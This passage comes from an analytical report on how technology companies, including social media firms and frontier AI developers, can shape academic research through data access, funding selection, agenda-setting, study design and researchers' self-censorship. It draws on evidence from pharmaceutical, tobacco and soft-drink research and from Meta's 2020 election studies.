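The two sides disagreed about why Facebook acted. Clark wrote that the extension had collected data about people who never agreed to it, and that the researchers had turned down a more complete set of election ad data. The researchers replied that they collected no private information about users and that privacy was a pretext. Clark also linked the decision to Facebook's privacy obligations under an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Samuel Levine, then acting head of the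 FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order did not bar exceptions for good-faith research. According to Levine, Facebook had by then acknowledged that the order did not require it to act.

The researchers' lawyers pointed out that Facebook closed the accounts hours after Edelson told the company about a study of misinformation on the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't establish a motive alone, because Facebook had objected to the extension for a year. The closure also went beyond the extension, cutting off the team's access to Facebook's official ad archive and CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts. More than two dozen other researchers and journalists who got data through the project lost access too.

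Twitter's change affected far more researchers. *The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) reports that in 2021 the company opened an academic programme that let researchers collect up to 10 million posts a month. In February 2023, under Elon Musk, Twitter ended free access to its data, and it closed the academic programme that year. A new tier at $5,000 a month offered 1 million posts, a tenth of the old academic allowance. The cheapest enterprise plan cost $42,000 a month, according to Nieman Lab. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that the company, by then called X, told some researchers to pay that amount every month or delete all the data they had collected under the old terms.

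Before the change, researchers told the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a group that campaigns for access to such data, that more than 250 projects would be at risk. The coalition later surveyed 167 researchers, who reported that more than 100 projects had been cancelled, halted or moved to other platforms, according to CJR's *Q&A* (2023), an interview in the *Columbia Journalism Review*. The two figures come from different surveys, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the number of projects that survived. The people who responded probably also had the most to complain about. Still, some losses are certain, such as that of Botometer, a widely used tool from Indiana University for detecting automated accounts, which stopped working.

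Frontier AI companies have less reason to copy Twitter when it comes to model access. Selling that access is a large part of their business, so a professor who lost free credits could usually continue as a paying customer. The comparison fits better for usage data and special access, which most researchers can't buy.

Meta closed CrowdTangle on 14 August 2024 (Meta, *CrowdTangle*), although the Mozilla Foundation and several dozen groups and researchers had asked it to keep the tool running until the following January. Meta offered academics and non-profits access through a replacement, the Meta Content Library, but Fortune (2024) reported that most news organizations can't use it and that critics call it less useful.

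Google is about to end Perspective API, a free service that AI researchers use to score how likely a comment is to seem toxic to readers. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as the last day and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Google attributes the closure to advances in AI and a move to new challenges. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) describes the service as the de facto standard for measuring toxicity automatically, including in the output of language models. Once it closes, researchers won't be able to score new models on the scale they used for earlier ones. Google gave months of warning, so they can score existing texts before the closure, but they can't get scores for comparisons they think of later.

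Cases in which a frontier AI company ended an academic grant programme are harder to find. The obvious place to look is OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company set up in mid-2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* launched $10 million in grants for outside research on the same problem. In May 2024 both leaders of the team left and OpenAI disbanded the team. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power over four years but never delivered it.

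There seems to be no public account of what then happened to the grants. OpenAI may have paid every dollar, since dissolving a team doesn't cancel contracts with universities. Grantees may still have lost the staff who understood their projects and could have argued for a second award. OpenAI has since opened a safety fellowship, so it has not given up on outside safety research altogether, though The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* contrasts the fellowship with the company's record of dissolving safety teams.

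Anthropic has moved from small economics awards to a $200 million fund. It no longer accepts applications for the earlier awards, which paid for six-month projects. An economist who won the largest of them would need a project twenty times the size to meet the new fund's minimum, and would have to apply through an institution. That economist could therefore lose Anthropic as a funder without the company cancelling a grant or breaking a promise.

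No public case clearly shows a frontier AI company ending a researcher's support because of criticism. But even several such cases might leave no clear public evidence, since a company that disliked a paper could let the award expire and reject the next application without giving a reason.

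## How can a funder influence findings without telling anyone what to find?

Even without punishing critics, a company could affect what researchers find out about its products. It can fund researchers whose methods already suit it, decide which questions get money, pay for research into other causes of a harm, or influence study design. Researchers who depend on the company may also hold back without being asked. None of this requires anyone to falsify a result, so a search for fraud would not detect it.

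### Industrial selection

Industrial selection means funding researchers whose existing methods or views suit the funder, without altering anyone's results. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, illustrate it with a once widely prescribed class of drugs that suppressed arrhythmias, or irregular heartbeats. Most heart attacks began with an arrhythmia, so many cardiologists expected the drugs to prevent heart attacks.

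Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who proposed this idea in 1979, warned that the drugs could also make arrhythmias worse. Lown's group treated only high-risk patients and judged a drug by how many of them died, while Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle judged it by how well it suppressed arrhythmias. Studies of suppression took days or weeks, but counting deaths took years and cost far more.

Drug companies funded researchers like Morganroth and Winkle, and arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US drug regulator should evaluate these drugs. One speaker there called measuring deaths "unreasonably expensive". The funded researchers published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on the regulator's advisory panels. Their method gradually became the default, even for researchers without company money. Morganroth held the same views before and after working with the companies.

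A large trial then compared death rates. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients given one of two such drugs had died (8.3%), against 26 of 743 on a placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991). Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs killed tens or possibly hundreds of thousands of people.

When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled Winkle's contracts. This reduced the amount of research using stricter methods, as selection does, but it could also have frightened other researchers.

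To separate the effect of selection from that of fear, Holman and Bruner built a computer model in which no researcher changes their mind because of money. Twenty simulated researchers choose between two treatments, one that works 50% of the time and one that works 45% of the time. In the heart-drug case, the better treatment is no drug. Each round, every researcher tests the treatment they think is better, then updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of colleagues they are in contact with.

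The researchers measure success differently, so some methods make the worse treatment look better than it is. A company funds any researcher whose method overstates its drug's success by more than a set margin, such as three percentage points. Each researcher starts with 50 to 100 tests per round, and funding adds 20 or 100 more. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and a newcomer adopts the method of an existing researcher, most likely a productive one.

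Holman and Bruner found that even modest funding made the group less likely to settle on the better treatment, and more funding reduced the chance further. When all the researchers used the same method, the company had no basis for choosing among them, and its money made no difference. Selection therefore works only if researchers start with different methods, the field rewards output, and the funder is free to choose whom it supports.

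Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object that no real company could know in advance how far each researcher's method favours it. In their model of 100 researchers, the company starts without this knowledge and learns from results whom to keep funding. It could still lead the group to a false conclusion. But the modelled researchers learn only from funded studies, so a sole funder controls all the evidence, whereas in most fields no single company does.

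Both models show that selection can work, but not how often it does. They also leave out what happened in cardiology when researchers eventually tested the popular method more rigorously.

A simpler example shows how the numbers work. Suppose 100 research groups each publish one study of whether a product causes some harm, and it does. Fifty groups use a method that detects the harm 80% of the time, and fifty use one that detects it 30% of the time, so 55% of the studies find harm. Now a company doubles the output of the second fifty. They publish 100 studies to the others' 50, and the share that find harm falls to 47%:

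(50 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.3) / 150 = 70 / 150 ≈ 0.47.

If the next generation of groups learns its methods in proportion to output, about 33 groups will use the sensitive method and 67 will use the other. If the company keeps doubling the output of those 67 groups, the share falls to 40%.

| Stage | Studies using the 80% method | Studies using the 30% method | Share finding harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before company funding | 50 | 50 | 55% |
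| Company doubles the second kind | 50 | 100 | 47% |
| Next generation, funding continues | 33 | 133 | 40% |
| Generation after that, funding continues | 20 | 160 | 36% |

No one altered a result at any stage. The effect can also continue after the funding ends. If the company stopped paying after the first generation, the 33 and 67 groups would publish one study each, and the share would stay at 47%.

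Public money can make the problem worse. Suppose a public agency pays for 50 more studies after the company has doubled the second fifty's output. If the agency rewards the most productive groups, all its money goes to groups the company already funds, and the share finding harm falls from 47% to 42.5%. If it ignores company-funded output and spreads the money evenly, the share rises to 49%.

Holman and Bruner found the same pattern in their model, where the agency funded anyone who ran more than 75 tests per round. About half the researchers would have qualified on their own, but with 20 extra tests from the company, about nine in ten would have. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto doubt that an agency could reliably tell which work a company had paid for. In their simulations, a second funder that chose researchers at random weakened the company's influence without having to identify the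 work it had funded.

An investigator could test for selection by comparing the methods that funded researchers used before their first award with those of applicants the company rejected. If the funded group already used methods more favourable to the company and kept using them, selection would be the likely explanation. If they changed methods after the award, the money probably influenced them. Anyone can read the funded researchers' earlier papers, but usually only the company has the list of rejected applicants.

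### Choosing the questions

Agenda-setting means choosing which questions to fund. Every funder does this, so the concern is whether a company leaves out questions that could hurt it and whether anyone else will fund them. Suppose OpenAI funded twenty good studies of how ChatGPT helps teenagers with homework and none of whether it makes them lonelier. Every finding could be correct, and parents would still know little about its effect on loneliness. Agenda-setting works only if researchers change topics to get funding, and there is good evidence that established scientists are slow to do so.

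In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied targeted calls for grant applications by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Each call set aside about $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Myers measured how closely each call matched scientists' earlier papers and looked at who applied.

Scientists cared far more about how closely a project matched their past work than about the amount of funding. They valued a project one standard deviation closer as much as a fourfold increase in expected funding. One standard deviation is a small step. In an online appendix, Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, for whom the step is roughly the difference between next testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys and testing a vaccine against the monkey relative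 of HIV.

An earlier version of the study put the cost of such a change in direction at an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract posted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (*The elasticity of science*, 2018). In a later article, *Scientist led or mission oriented*, Myers (2019) estimated that a scientist would need to expect about $4 million to change direction by 30%, which is more than any common NIH grant pays. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being among the 1% of scientists whose work best matched a funding call had roughly 100 times as large an effect on whether a scientist applied as being at the 80th percentile did.

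By this measure, a $100,000 gift from Google would not lead an established professor far from their subject. Anthropic's planned economics projects, at $5 million to $30 million each, are large enough to do so, though a team would share the money. These estimates concern expected funding, the size of the award multiplied by the chance of winning it, so a certain $1 million counts for as much as a one-in-five chance of $5 million. A company can therefore get the same effect with a smaller sum by offering it directly to one person.

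A funder could probably get AI researchers to change topics for less money than the scientists Myers studied would need. A single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, while a computer scientist who switches from testing chatbots for bias to testing them for flattery may need little more than new test questions. Doctoral students should need even less money to switch, because they have little past work to leave behind.

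A funder may also need to keep paying to maintain its influence over topics. Myers compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated NIH budget limits. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call, but both effects faded after four to five years. It is therefore usually cheaper for a company to find a researcher who already works on a convenient question than to get another researcher to switch to it.

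Agenda-setting is visible in what a company invites researchers to study, but its effects are harder to measure. An investigator could check whether papers on a topic increase after a company's call for proposals and decline when the funding ends, and could compare the company's questions with those that doctors, regulators and users are asking. Studies that were never written leave almost no trace, except perhaps in rejected applications.

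### Paying for research on other causes

Most harms have several causes, and a company can pay for good research on the ones it isn't responsible for. Tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos and lung cancer, and Coca-Cola funded research on inactivity and obesity, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues report. Such research can be sound, and even important, while drawing attention away from the company's product.

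Suppose researchers have published ten studies on chatbots and teenage loneliness and ten on other causes, such as moving to a new school. A company then pays for forty more on the other causes. The share of studies about chatbots falls from a half to a sixth, and an official who reads a summary of the field might conclude that chatbots are a minor cause, even though the evidence against them is as strong as before.

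A company can also divert attention from its product's design to the people who use it. It might fund research on which teenagers use a chatbot too much, but none on whether the chatbot's replies encourage them to keep talking. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that social media companies have supported research that shifts responsibility to users.

A company that funds research on other causes of a problem is not necessarily diverting attention from its own product, because it may be curious or want to help. An investigator would need to check whether any of the research the company funds on the subject examines that product. OpenAI's programme on teenagers may prefer studies that involve ChatGPT, which counts against diversion, but it could still end up funding studies of teenagers' habits and none of ChatGPT's design. Internal documents would be the best evidence of motive, but outsiders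 rarely see them.

### Study design

Researchers must decide whom to study, for how long, what to measure and how much evidence to demand. They can often defend several choices, some of which make a harm harder to find. For example, Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that experiments where people take a short break from social media can miss harms that build up over years.

The number of people in a study also affects whether it detects a real difference. Suppose heavy chatbot use raises the share of teenagers who are severely lonely from 5% to 10%. A study that uses the standard threshold for statistical significance would detect the difference about 80% of the time with 435 teenagers in each group, but only about 30% of the time with 115 in each group. Most studies of the smaller size would report no significant difference, which a company's press office could present as reassuring.

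Researchers can also raise or lower the threshold for statistical significance. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that Meta's own researchers used a lenient threshold in a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being. A study of the 2020 US election by Meta and academics used a stricter test, under which an apparent effect on votes for Donald Trump was no longer significant. Researchers who test many outcomes have good reason to be strict, so the difference doesn't establish bad faith, but the choice of threshold helped decide which effects counted as significant.

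A company can influence a study's design if the plan needs its approval, as it did Meta's in the election research. The project's independent observer called that arrangement "independence by permission". The company can also limit the data it supplies, for example by sharing how many messages teenagers send but not what they say. Even advice can influence the design, because a researcher who wants a grant has a reason to use the test the funder recommends.

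Ordinary quality checks can miss this kind of influence. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto cite reviews of drug research in which company-funded studies were more likely to favour the sponsor, although they scored at least as well on standard measures of quality. A dated copy of the study plan, saved before the company commented on it, would show what changed. Another researcher could also study the same question using a design that the company had no part in choosing. If the answers differed, the researchers would at least know which choice to debate.

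### Anticipatory restraint

Anticipatory restraint means avoiding a question or softening a finding for fear of losing support, though nobody has threatened to end it. It requires a researcher who needs the support, a company free to end it, and some uncertainty about how the company would react to criticism.

Suppose a researcher has a critical paper ready to publish. Call its value to the researcher's career 1. If the company renews its support, the researcher can write three more papers, so renewal is worth 3. If the researcher thinks that publishing will raise the risk of non-renewal by *d*, the expected gain from publishing is

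1 − 3*d*.

This is negative when *d* is greater than one third, so a researcher who thinks the paper would raise the risk of non-renewal from 10% to 50% expects to lose by publishing it.

Researchers can also publish a milder version of a paper, and a much smaller fear is enough to make them do so. Suppose the milder paper is worth 0.8 and carries no extra risk. The blunt version adds only 0.2, so a researcher who chooses it loses on average once *d* is above 0.2 / 3, or about 7%. If these values are roughly right, softening should be much more common than silence. It is also harder to spot, because the paper still appears.

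A company can influence findings even if it never cuts off anyone's funding. Suppose it would tolerate any criticism, but researchers don't know this, and their guesses about how much a critical paper raises their risk of losing funding are spread evenly between zero and 60 percentage points. The average guess is 30 points, below the threshold of one third, but four in nine researchers would be above the threshold and hold their papers back. Since those papers never appear, the researchers don't find out that the company would have tolerated them.

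The lack of a public case in which a frontier AI company punished a critic is weak evidence either way, because companies may tolerate criticism or researchers may avoid it. Unexplained rejections add to the uncertainty. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest a similar problem with data. Researchers who collect public posts themselves may hesitate to publish if they also rely on the company's official data feed, though the paper does not measure this.

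Surveys could miss researchers who hold back criticism of a funder, because some would not admit it and others would not have noticed. The timing of their papers might reveal more. If the same researchers publish their harshest papers soon after a renewal and their mildest ones just before the next decision, fear of losing support is a plausible reason. Another test would be to compare researchers on five-year awards with similar researchers on one-year awards, provided the company did not give the longer awards to researchers already friendly to it.

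### Does an unused power do any harm?

In the calculation above, a company's power is harmful only when researchers fear it. The political philosopher Philip Pettit goes further, arguing that people are free only if nobody has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis", whether or not anyone uses that capacity.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* explains the idea with the example of a slave whose kindly master mostly leaves his slaves alone. If freedom were only the absence of interference, this slave would be fairly free, and a slave who learned to stay on the master's good side would become freer each year. Pettit and others who hold the republican view find both conclusions absurd, because the master could still interfere whenever he liked.

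Professors who depend on a company's funding can leave, which makes their dependence far less serious. But a researcher who has learned which topics the company likes may have no applications rejected for years without becoming any more independent of it.

Critics, including the philosophers Robert Goodin, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that Pettit has only redescribed how secure people are against interference. Jonah Goldwater argues that the supposed examples of unfreedom without interference do involve interference. On either view, a company's power over research matters only through what it does, or might do, to researchers. If the company would never end support over criticism, and researchers rightly trusted it not to, its power to do so would not change any paper.

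Pettit answers that interference can be made unlikely by giving people a kinder master or a less powerful one, but only the second makes them freer. A kind master can also change, and so can a company after a lawsuit, a bad year or a change of owner, as academics who relied on Twitter's data discovered.

The objection is stronger for science than for politics. Pettit is concerned with people's standing, while readers of a paper mostly want to know whether its finding is true, and a power that nobody fears does not make a finding false. But readers can't tell whether a researcher was afraid, and they could check a contract that removed the company's power. Limits on a company's discretion are therefore worth having even if the company has behaved well so far.

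On one common reading of "arbitrary" in Pettit's definition, power is not arbitrary if effective rules, known to everyone concerned, control its use. A company that could refuse renewal only on published grounds would have less arbitrary power than one that could refuse for any reason, even if both refused the same number of people. A researcher who needed the company less would also be less exposed to its power.

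### What limits a funder's influence

If a company withdraws its funding, tenure protects a professor's job and usually their salary, but it doesn't protect the doctoral students and junior researchers whom that funding often pays. A professor with nothing to fear personally might still soften a sentence to keep a student employed.

Having several funders more directly reduces what a researcher loses if a company doesn't renew its funding. If other funders would replace two thirds of that loss, renewal would be worth one paper instead of three, and even a researcher certain to lose the funding would lose only as much as they gained from publishing. This helps less when the company supplies something that nobody else has, such as its users' records.

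Concern for reputation can push a researcher to publish a critical finding or to withhold it. A well-supported finding against a famous product may bring citations and invitations. If that makes the critical paper worth two ordinary ones, the threshold for holding back rises from one third to two thirds. Colleagues who learn that a researcher withheld a result may also stop trusting the rest of their work. But a young researcher who hopes to be hired by the company may care more about its opinion.

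A company has its own reasons not to drop researchers who criticise it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues observe that companies support academics partly because people see in-house research as less legitimate. A company known for dropping its critics would lose some of that benefit. Companies also need to know what is wrong with their products to fix them, so OpenAI has an interest in the trustworthy findings it asks for in its teenager programme.

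These limits mainly protect against pressure and fear, and do little to stop industrial selection. A researcher who sincerely prefers the less sensitive method has no need to soften findings and no reason to be afraid, and may be especially useful to a company that wants credible results. The drug companies could point out that Morganroth had held the same views before they paid for any of the research.

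Selection has less effect when researchers who use other methods also have the money to use them. In the heart-drug case, the correction came from the trial that counted deaths, and many of the researchers who led it had taken company funding.

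## What happened when other industries paid for research on their own products?

The heart-drug disaster involved only one class of medicines, so it can't show how often company funding goes with favourable findings. Researchers have measured this for drugs, tobacco and soft drinks by sorting published studies by who paid for them and comparing their conclusions. In all three industries, research with company ties favoured the company more often than other research did. Social media is a closer parallel to AI because the companies also hold the data, but the evidence there is mostly about researchers' ties to the companies and much less about their findings.

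### Medicine

The largest comparison comes from Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. In Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Lundh and colleagues gathered 75 papers that compared manufacturers' studies of their own drugs and devices with studies with other sponsors. These papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

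Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). So if 50 in 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 in 100 industry-sponsored ones would. The conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed less often with their results. The review's evidence on side effects was inconclusive, because only four papers had usable figures and the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93.

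Sloppy trials don't explain the gap. Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other studies on the usual weak points, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments and whether they lost track of them. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. But these checks cover how researchers ran a trial, so a company can pass them all while testing its drug against a less effective one or at a dose that favors it.

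The main limitation is that nobody assigned sponsors to studies at random. Companies may pay for large trials mainly when a drug already looks promising, while public funders may take on harder questions. Some of the gap would then reflect better drugs. Lundh and colleagues write that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, but this kind of comparison can't establish causation. They grade their evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

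The pattern has persisted in recent trials. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* looked at 409 industry-sponsored trials. Of those funded only by industry, 92% favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those with shared funding, which were not independent of industry either. Trials are often highly cited because the treatment worked, so both figures are probably higher than for trials in general.

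### Tobacco and soft drinks

*Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 review articles from 1980 to 1995 on whether other people's smoke damages health. Thirty-nine concluded that passive smoking is not harmful, and authors with ties to the tobacco industry wrote 29 of those 39.

Barnes and Bero then adjusted for each article's quality, topic, year and peer-review status. Industry affiliation was the only factor that predicted the conclusion, with an odds ratio of 88.4. If 10% of unaffiliated reviews found no harm, that ratio would mean about 91% of affiliated reviews found none, which is about nine times the share, not 88 times. The estimate is very imprecise, with a confidence interval from 16.4 to 476.5, but even the low end would mean about 65%.

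Barnes and Bero studied reviews of the health effects of passive smoking, and counted authors as affiliated with the tobacco industry if they had taken its money or joined in activities it sponsored. Some of these authors may have doubted the harm before any company approached them. The study can't show whether the industry changed researchers' minds or chose ones who already agreed with it, which is called industrial selection. Either way, a health official who read only the affiliated reviews would have wrongly concluded that passive smoking is harmless.

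The soft-drink evidence is smaller and more open to dispute. *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias* (Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues, 2013) examined 17 systematic reviews of whether sugary drinks cause weight gain. One review reached separate conclusions for adults and children, giving 18 conclusions in all. Five of the six conclusions from reviews with a declared link to the food industry found no clear association, compared with two of the twelve from reviews without one. Reviews with a declared link were thus five times as likely to find no clear association, but with so few reviews the confidence interval is wide (1.29 to 19.34).

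The five reviews that found no link declared ties to Coca-Cola and PepsiCo, a sugar trade body, a sugar company or drinks associations. The sixth review with a declared tie did find a link, but its tie was to the Institute for Public Health and Water Research, which is not a sugar or soft-drink business. None of the five claimed that sugary drinks are good for you. Most said that the evidence was inconclusive, which is enough for a company that wants to delay a tax or a warning label. Industry paid directly for four of the reviews, and three of those stated that the funder had no part in choosing or interpreting the studies.

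Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues relied on the industry ties that authors declared, so they would have missed undeclared ones. They also considered the objection that the independent researchers might be the biased ones, out of hostility to the industry. They answered that the two largest and best trials in children, both newer than the reviews with industry ties, supported the link with weight gain.

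In two studies of research on drinks, work with industry ties or funding had more favourable findings. *Correction* (Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero, 2020), which fixes a typing error in an earlier paper on artificially sweetened drinks, reports favourable conclusions in 18 of 22 reviews by authors with food-industry ties, against 1 of 9 by other authors. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes a study of original research on milk, juice and soft drinks. None of the 16 human trials sponsored solely by industry reported an unfavourable result, compared with 7 of the other 19.

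Six fossil-fuel companies gave US universities more than $700 million between 2010 and 2020, according to a study reported by Mother Jones (2026). Its lead author, Noel Healy, argues that the money lets a regulated industry shape the questions researchers ask. That may be right, but the study did not compare the findings of funded and unfunded researchers, and the amount of funding alone doesn't show whether it affected those findings. The MIT Energy Initiative has said that its funders have no control over what its reports find.

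### Social media: who has ties

Scientists can study sugar without a soda company's help, but they need Facebook's cooperation to study what it shows its users. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) measured how common industry ties are in the field's best-known work. They took 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four sister journals, and searched public records for the authors' links to Meta, Google, Microsoft and X. They counted funding, employment and joint work with company staff if the link fell within the journal's required disclosure period of three to five years.

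By this measure, 49% of the articles had a tie that the authors should have disclosed, but readers could have identified a tie from the printed article in only 20%. Of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42% had one.

These figures count an article if even one author has a tie, though only 21% of the 1,210 authors had one. The tie need not concern the product in the paper, so a Google grant counts in an article about Twitter. But the search missed many ties. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared public records with the CVs of academics who had served as journal editors, they found that the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded them.

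The top tenth of authors had 79% of the support, measured in company-years. An author gets one company-year for each year of funding from, or collaboration with, each company. The public records don't give shares of the money, so a professor with small grants from Meta and Google in the same year would score two, while one with a single $1 million grant would score one. The average author had 1.27 company-years and the highest had 33.

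The same people often judge the field's papers. About a third of the academic editors had ties, as did 30% of the 82 reviewers whose names the journals had published. If the anonymous reviewers resemble the named ones, about 80% of the articles had at least one author, editor or reviewer with a tie. But few reviewers agree to have their names printed, and those who do may be unusual.

This study examined which topics researchers with industry ties work on, whereas the drug and soft-drink studies tested whether such researchers reach more favourable conclusions. Bak-Coleman and colleagues sorted the articles into five groups by the sources they cite. Ties were about as common as expected in work on mental health, political behaviour and social networks, unusually common in work on why people share misinformation, and rare in work on how platforms themselves operate. Research on why people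 share misinformation focuses on users, while research on how platforms operate focuses on the product, so one would expect this split if companies steered research towards users.

The authors say they can't show this. Companies may have drawn researchers towards the convenient subject, or picked researchers who already worked on it. Experiments on sharing headlines may also be easier to do with a company's help. The authors disclose their own links to companies too. One was on the team for a $50,000 Meta grant but received none of the money, and two belong to a centre that has had funding and cloud credits from Microsoft.

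### Meta's 2020 election studies

The most ambitious attempt to fix the access problem by agreement began in 2020, when Facebook, now Meta, let outside academics experiment on its users during the US presidential election, on better terms than most researchers get. According to Facebook (2020), the project began with help from Social Science One, a non-profit it had already tried to share data through. Two of the non-profit's committee chairs, the professors Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, led the outside team, and they, not Facebook, chose its 15 other members. The company could review papers to remove confidential or personal information, but it could not block them. Both sides registered their plans in advance so that nobody could quietly drop an awkward result. Facebook covered the costs of the research but did not pay the academics. Tucker told Bloomberg's Kurt Wagner (2020) that taking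 no money was "crucial to our independence".

Facebook also invited Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, to watch the project and report on it. Wagner spent more than 500 hours in about 350 meetings, held 41 interviews with members of the Meta and academic teams, and talked to other Meta employees, research funders and outside experts. Wagner concluded that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy, but that the project was not a model to copy because its independence was "independence by permission". Wagner described who decided what in an interview, Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

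| Matter | Who controlled it |
|---|---|
| Design of the experiments | The academics, but Meta refused to test new features that they might invent |
| Raw data on individual users | Meta; the academics could check code and watch analyses on a shared screen |
| Methods, interpretation and wording | The academics |
| Privacy and legal objections | Meta, which could stop work on these grounds |
| Order in which papers came out | Agreed jointly, with Meta guiding the discussion |
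| Changes to the platform during the study | Meta |

Academics who work with social media companies often become temporary employees, which lets them handle the raw data. This team refused Meta's money and would not accept that arrangement, so it worked without the raw data.

The academics also had to know what to ask for. The leaders of one study wanted data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* accepted the paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that another team on the project was using a different kind of network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was a misunderstanding or reticence. Former employees said that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. The Columbia Journalism Review reported more favorably that Meta provided virtually all the data requested and did not try to influence the work.

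The reason for the order of publication is also unclear. Meta's researchers thought the experiments would probably show small effects, and they recommended finishing those papers first. Experiments are also quicker to analyse and easier to publish in a leading journal. Either reason could explain the order, which made the first headlines good for Meta.

Four papers appeared in July 2023. In three experiments, the team gave some users a reverse-chronological feed, removed reshared posts, or cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third. Each change altered what people saw, but none measurably changed their political attitudes over three months. Clegg (2023), Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that the results added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of its platforms "alone"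 cause harmful polarisation. Stroud said this was "not the statement we would make", according to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*. By including the word "alone", Clegg was disputing a claim that hardly anyone had made, that Facebook was the only cause.

Stroud and Tucker's summary was more cautious. In the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, they said they did not know why attitudes had stayed the same. Three months may be too short to change attitudes, or the platforms may have shaped them years earlier.

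### The 63 emergency measures

The chronological-feed experiment, which ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, had a more serious problem. It compared that feed with Facebook's usual algorithm, but Meta had altered the algorithm for much of that time. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the feed around the election, many of them to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The paper on the experiment did not report these changes.

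The original study found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset and found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after election day. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Set the chronological feed's untrustworthy content at 100, so the algorithmic feed showed 59.1. Suppose the emergency measures cut that content by 24% for the 51 days of the 91-day experiment that followed the election. Without them, the algorithmic feed would have shown

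59.1 / (1 − 0.24 × 51/91) ≈ 68.

On these assumptions, the ordinary algorithm would still do better than the chronological feed, but by about 32% instead of 41%. The calculation mixes two definitions of "untrustworthy", and Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that a surge of election rumours could have distorted the 24% figure.

The changes matter even more for the finding on attitudes, because the experiment's comparison group had a feed that Meta was trying to calm. Finding no difference between that group and another is weak evidence about how the usual feed affects people in an ordinary year.

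Nobody outside Meta can work out the size of the problem, because the company has not published the full list of its 63 "break glass" measures. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of them, based on a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped to write. One pushed down posts that matched keywords for voter fraud. Meta switched it off on 30 November, in the middle of the experiment, and back on after the attack on the US Capitol. Another ranked publishers by news quality. Bagchi and colleagues could test the problem only because Meta had shared a dataset, which it had not updated since 2022.

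The study's researchers stood by their work and noted that they had warned against broad readings of it. Their paper did say that a different ranking system might have given different results. Meta said it had been open with the researchers about its actions and had no control over the paper's conclusions. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, the editor of *Science* thought no correction was warranted but published an editorial so that the paper's readers would know of the concerns.

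In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, two of the project's academics, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), rejected another group's claim that they had let industry partners control how the studies coded their variables. They agreed, however, that companies have too much power over data. Their critics answered in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* that relying on a platform's own categories, such as what counts as political, makes results hard for others to replicate.

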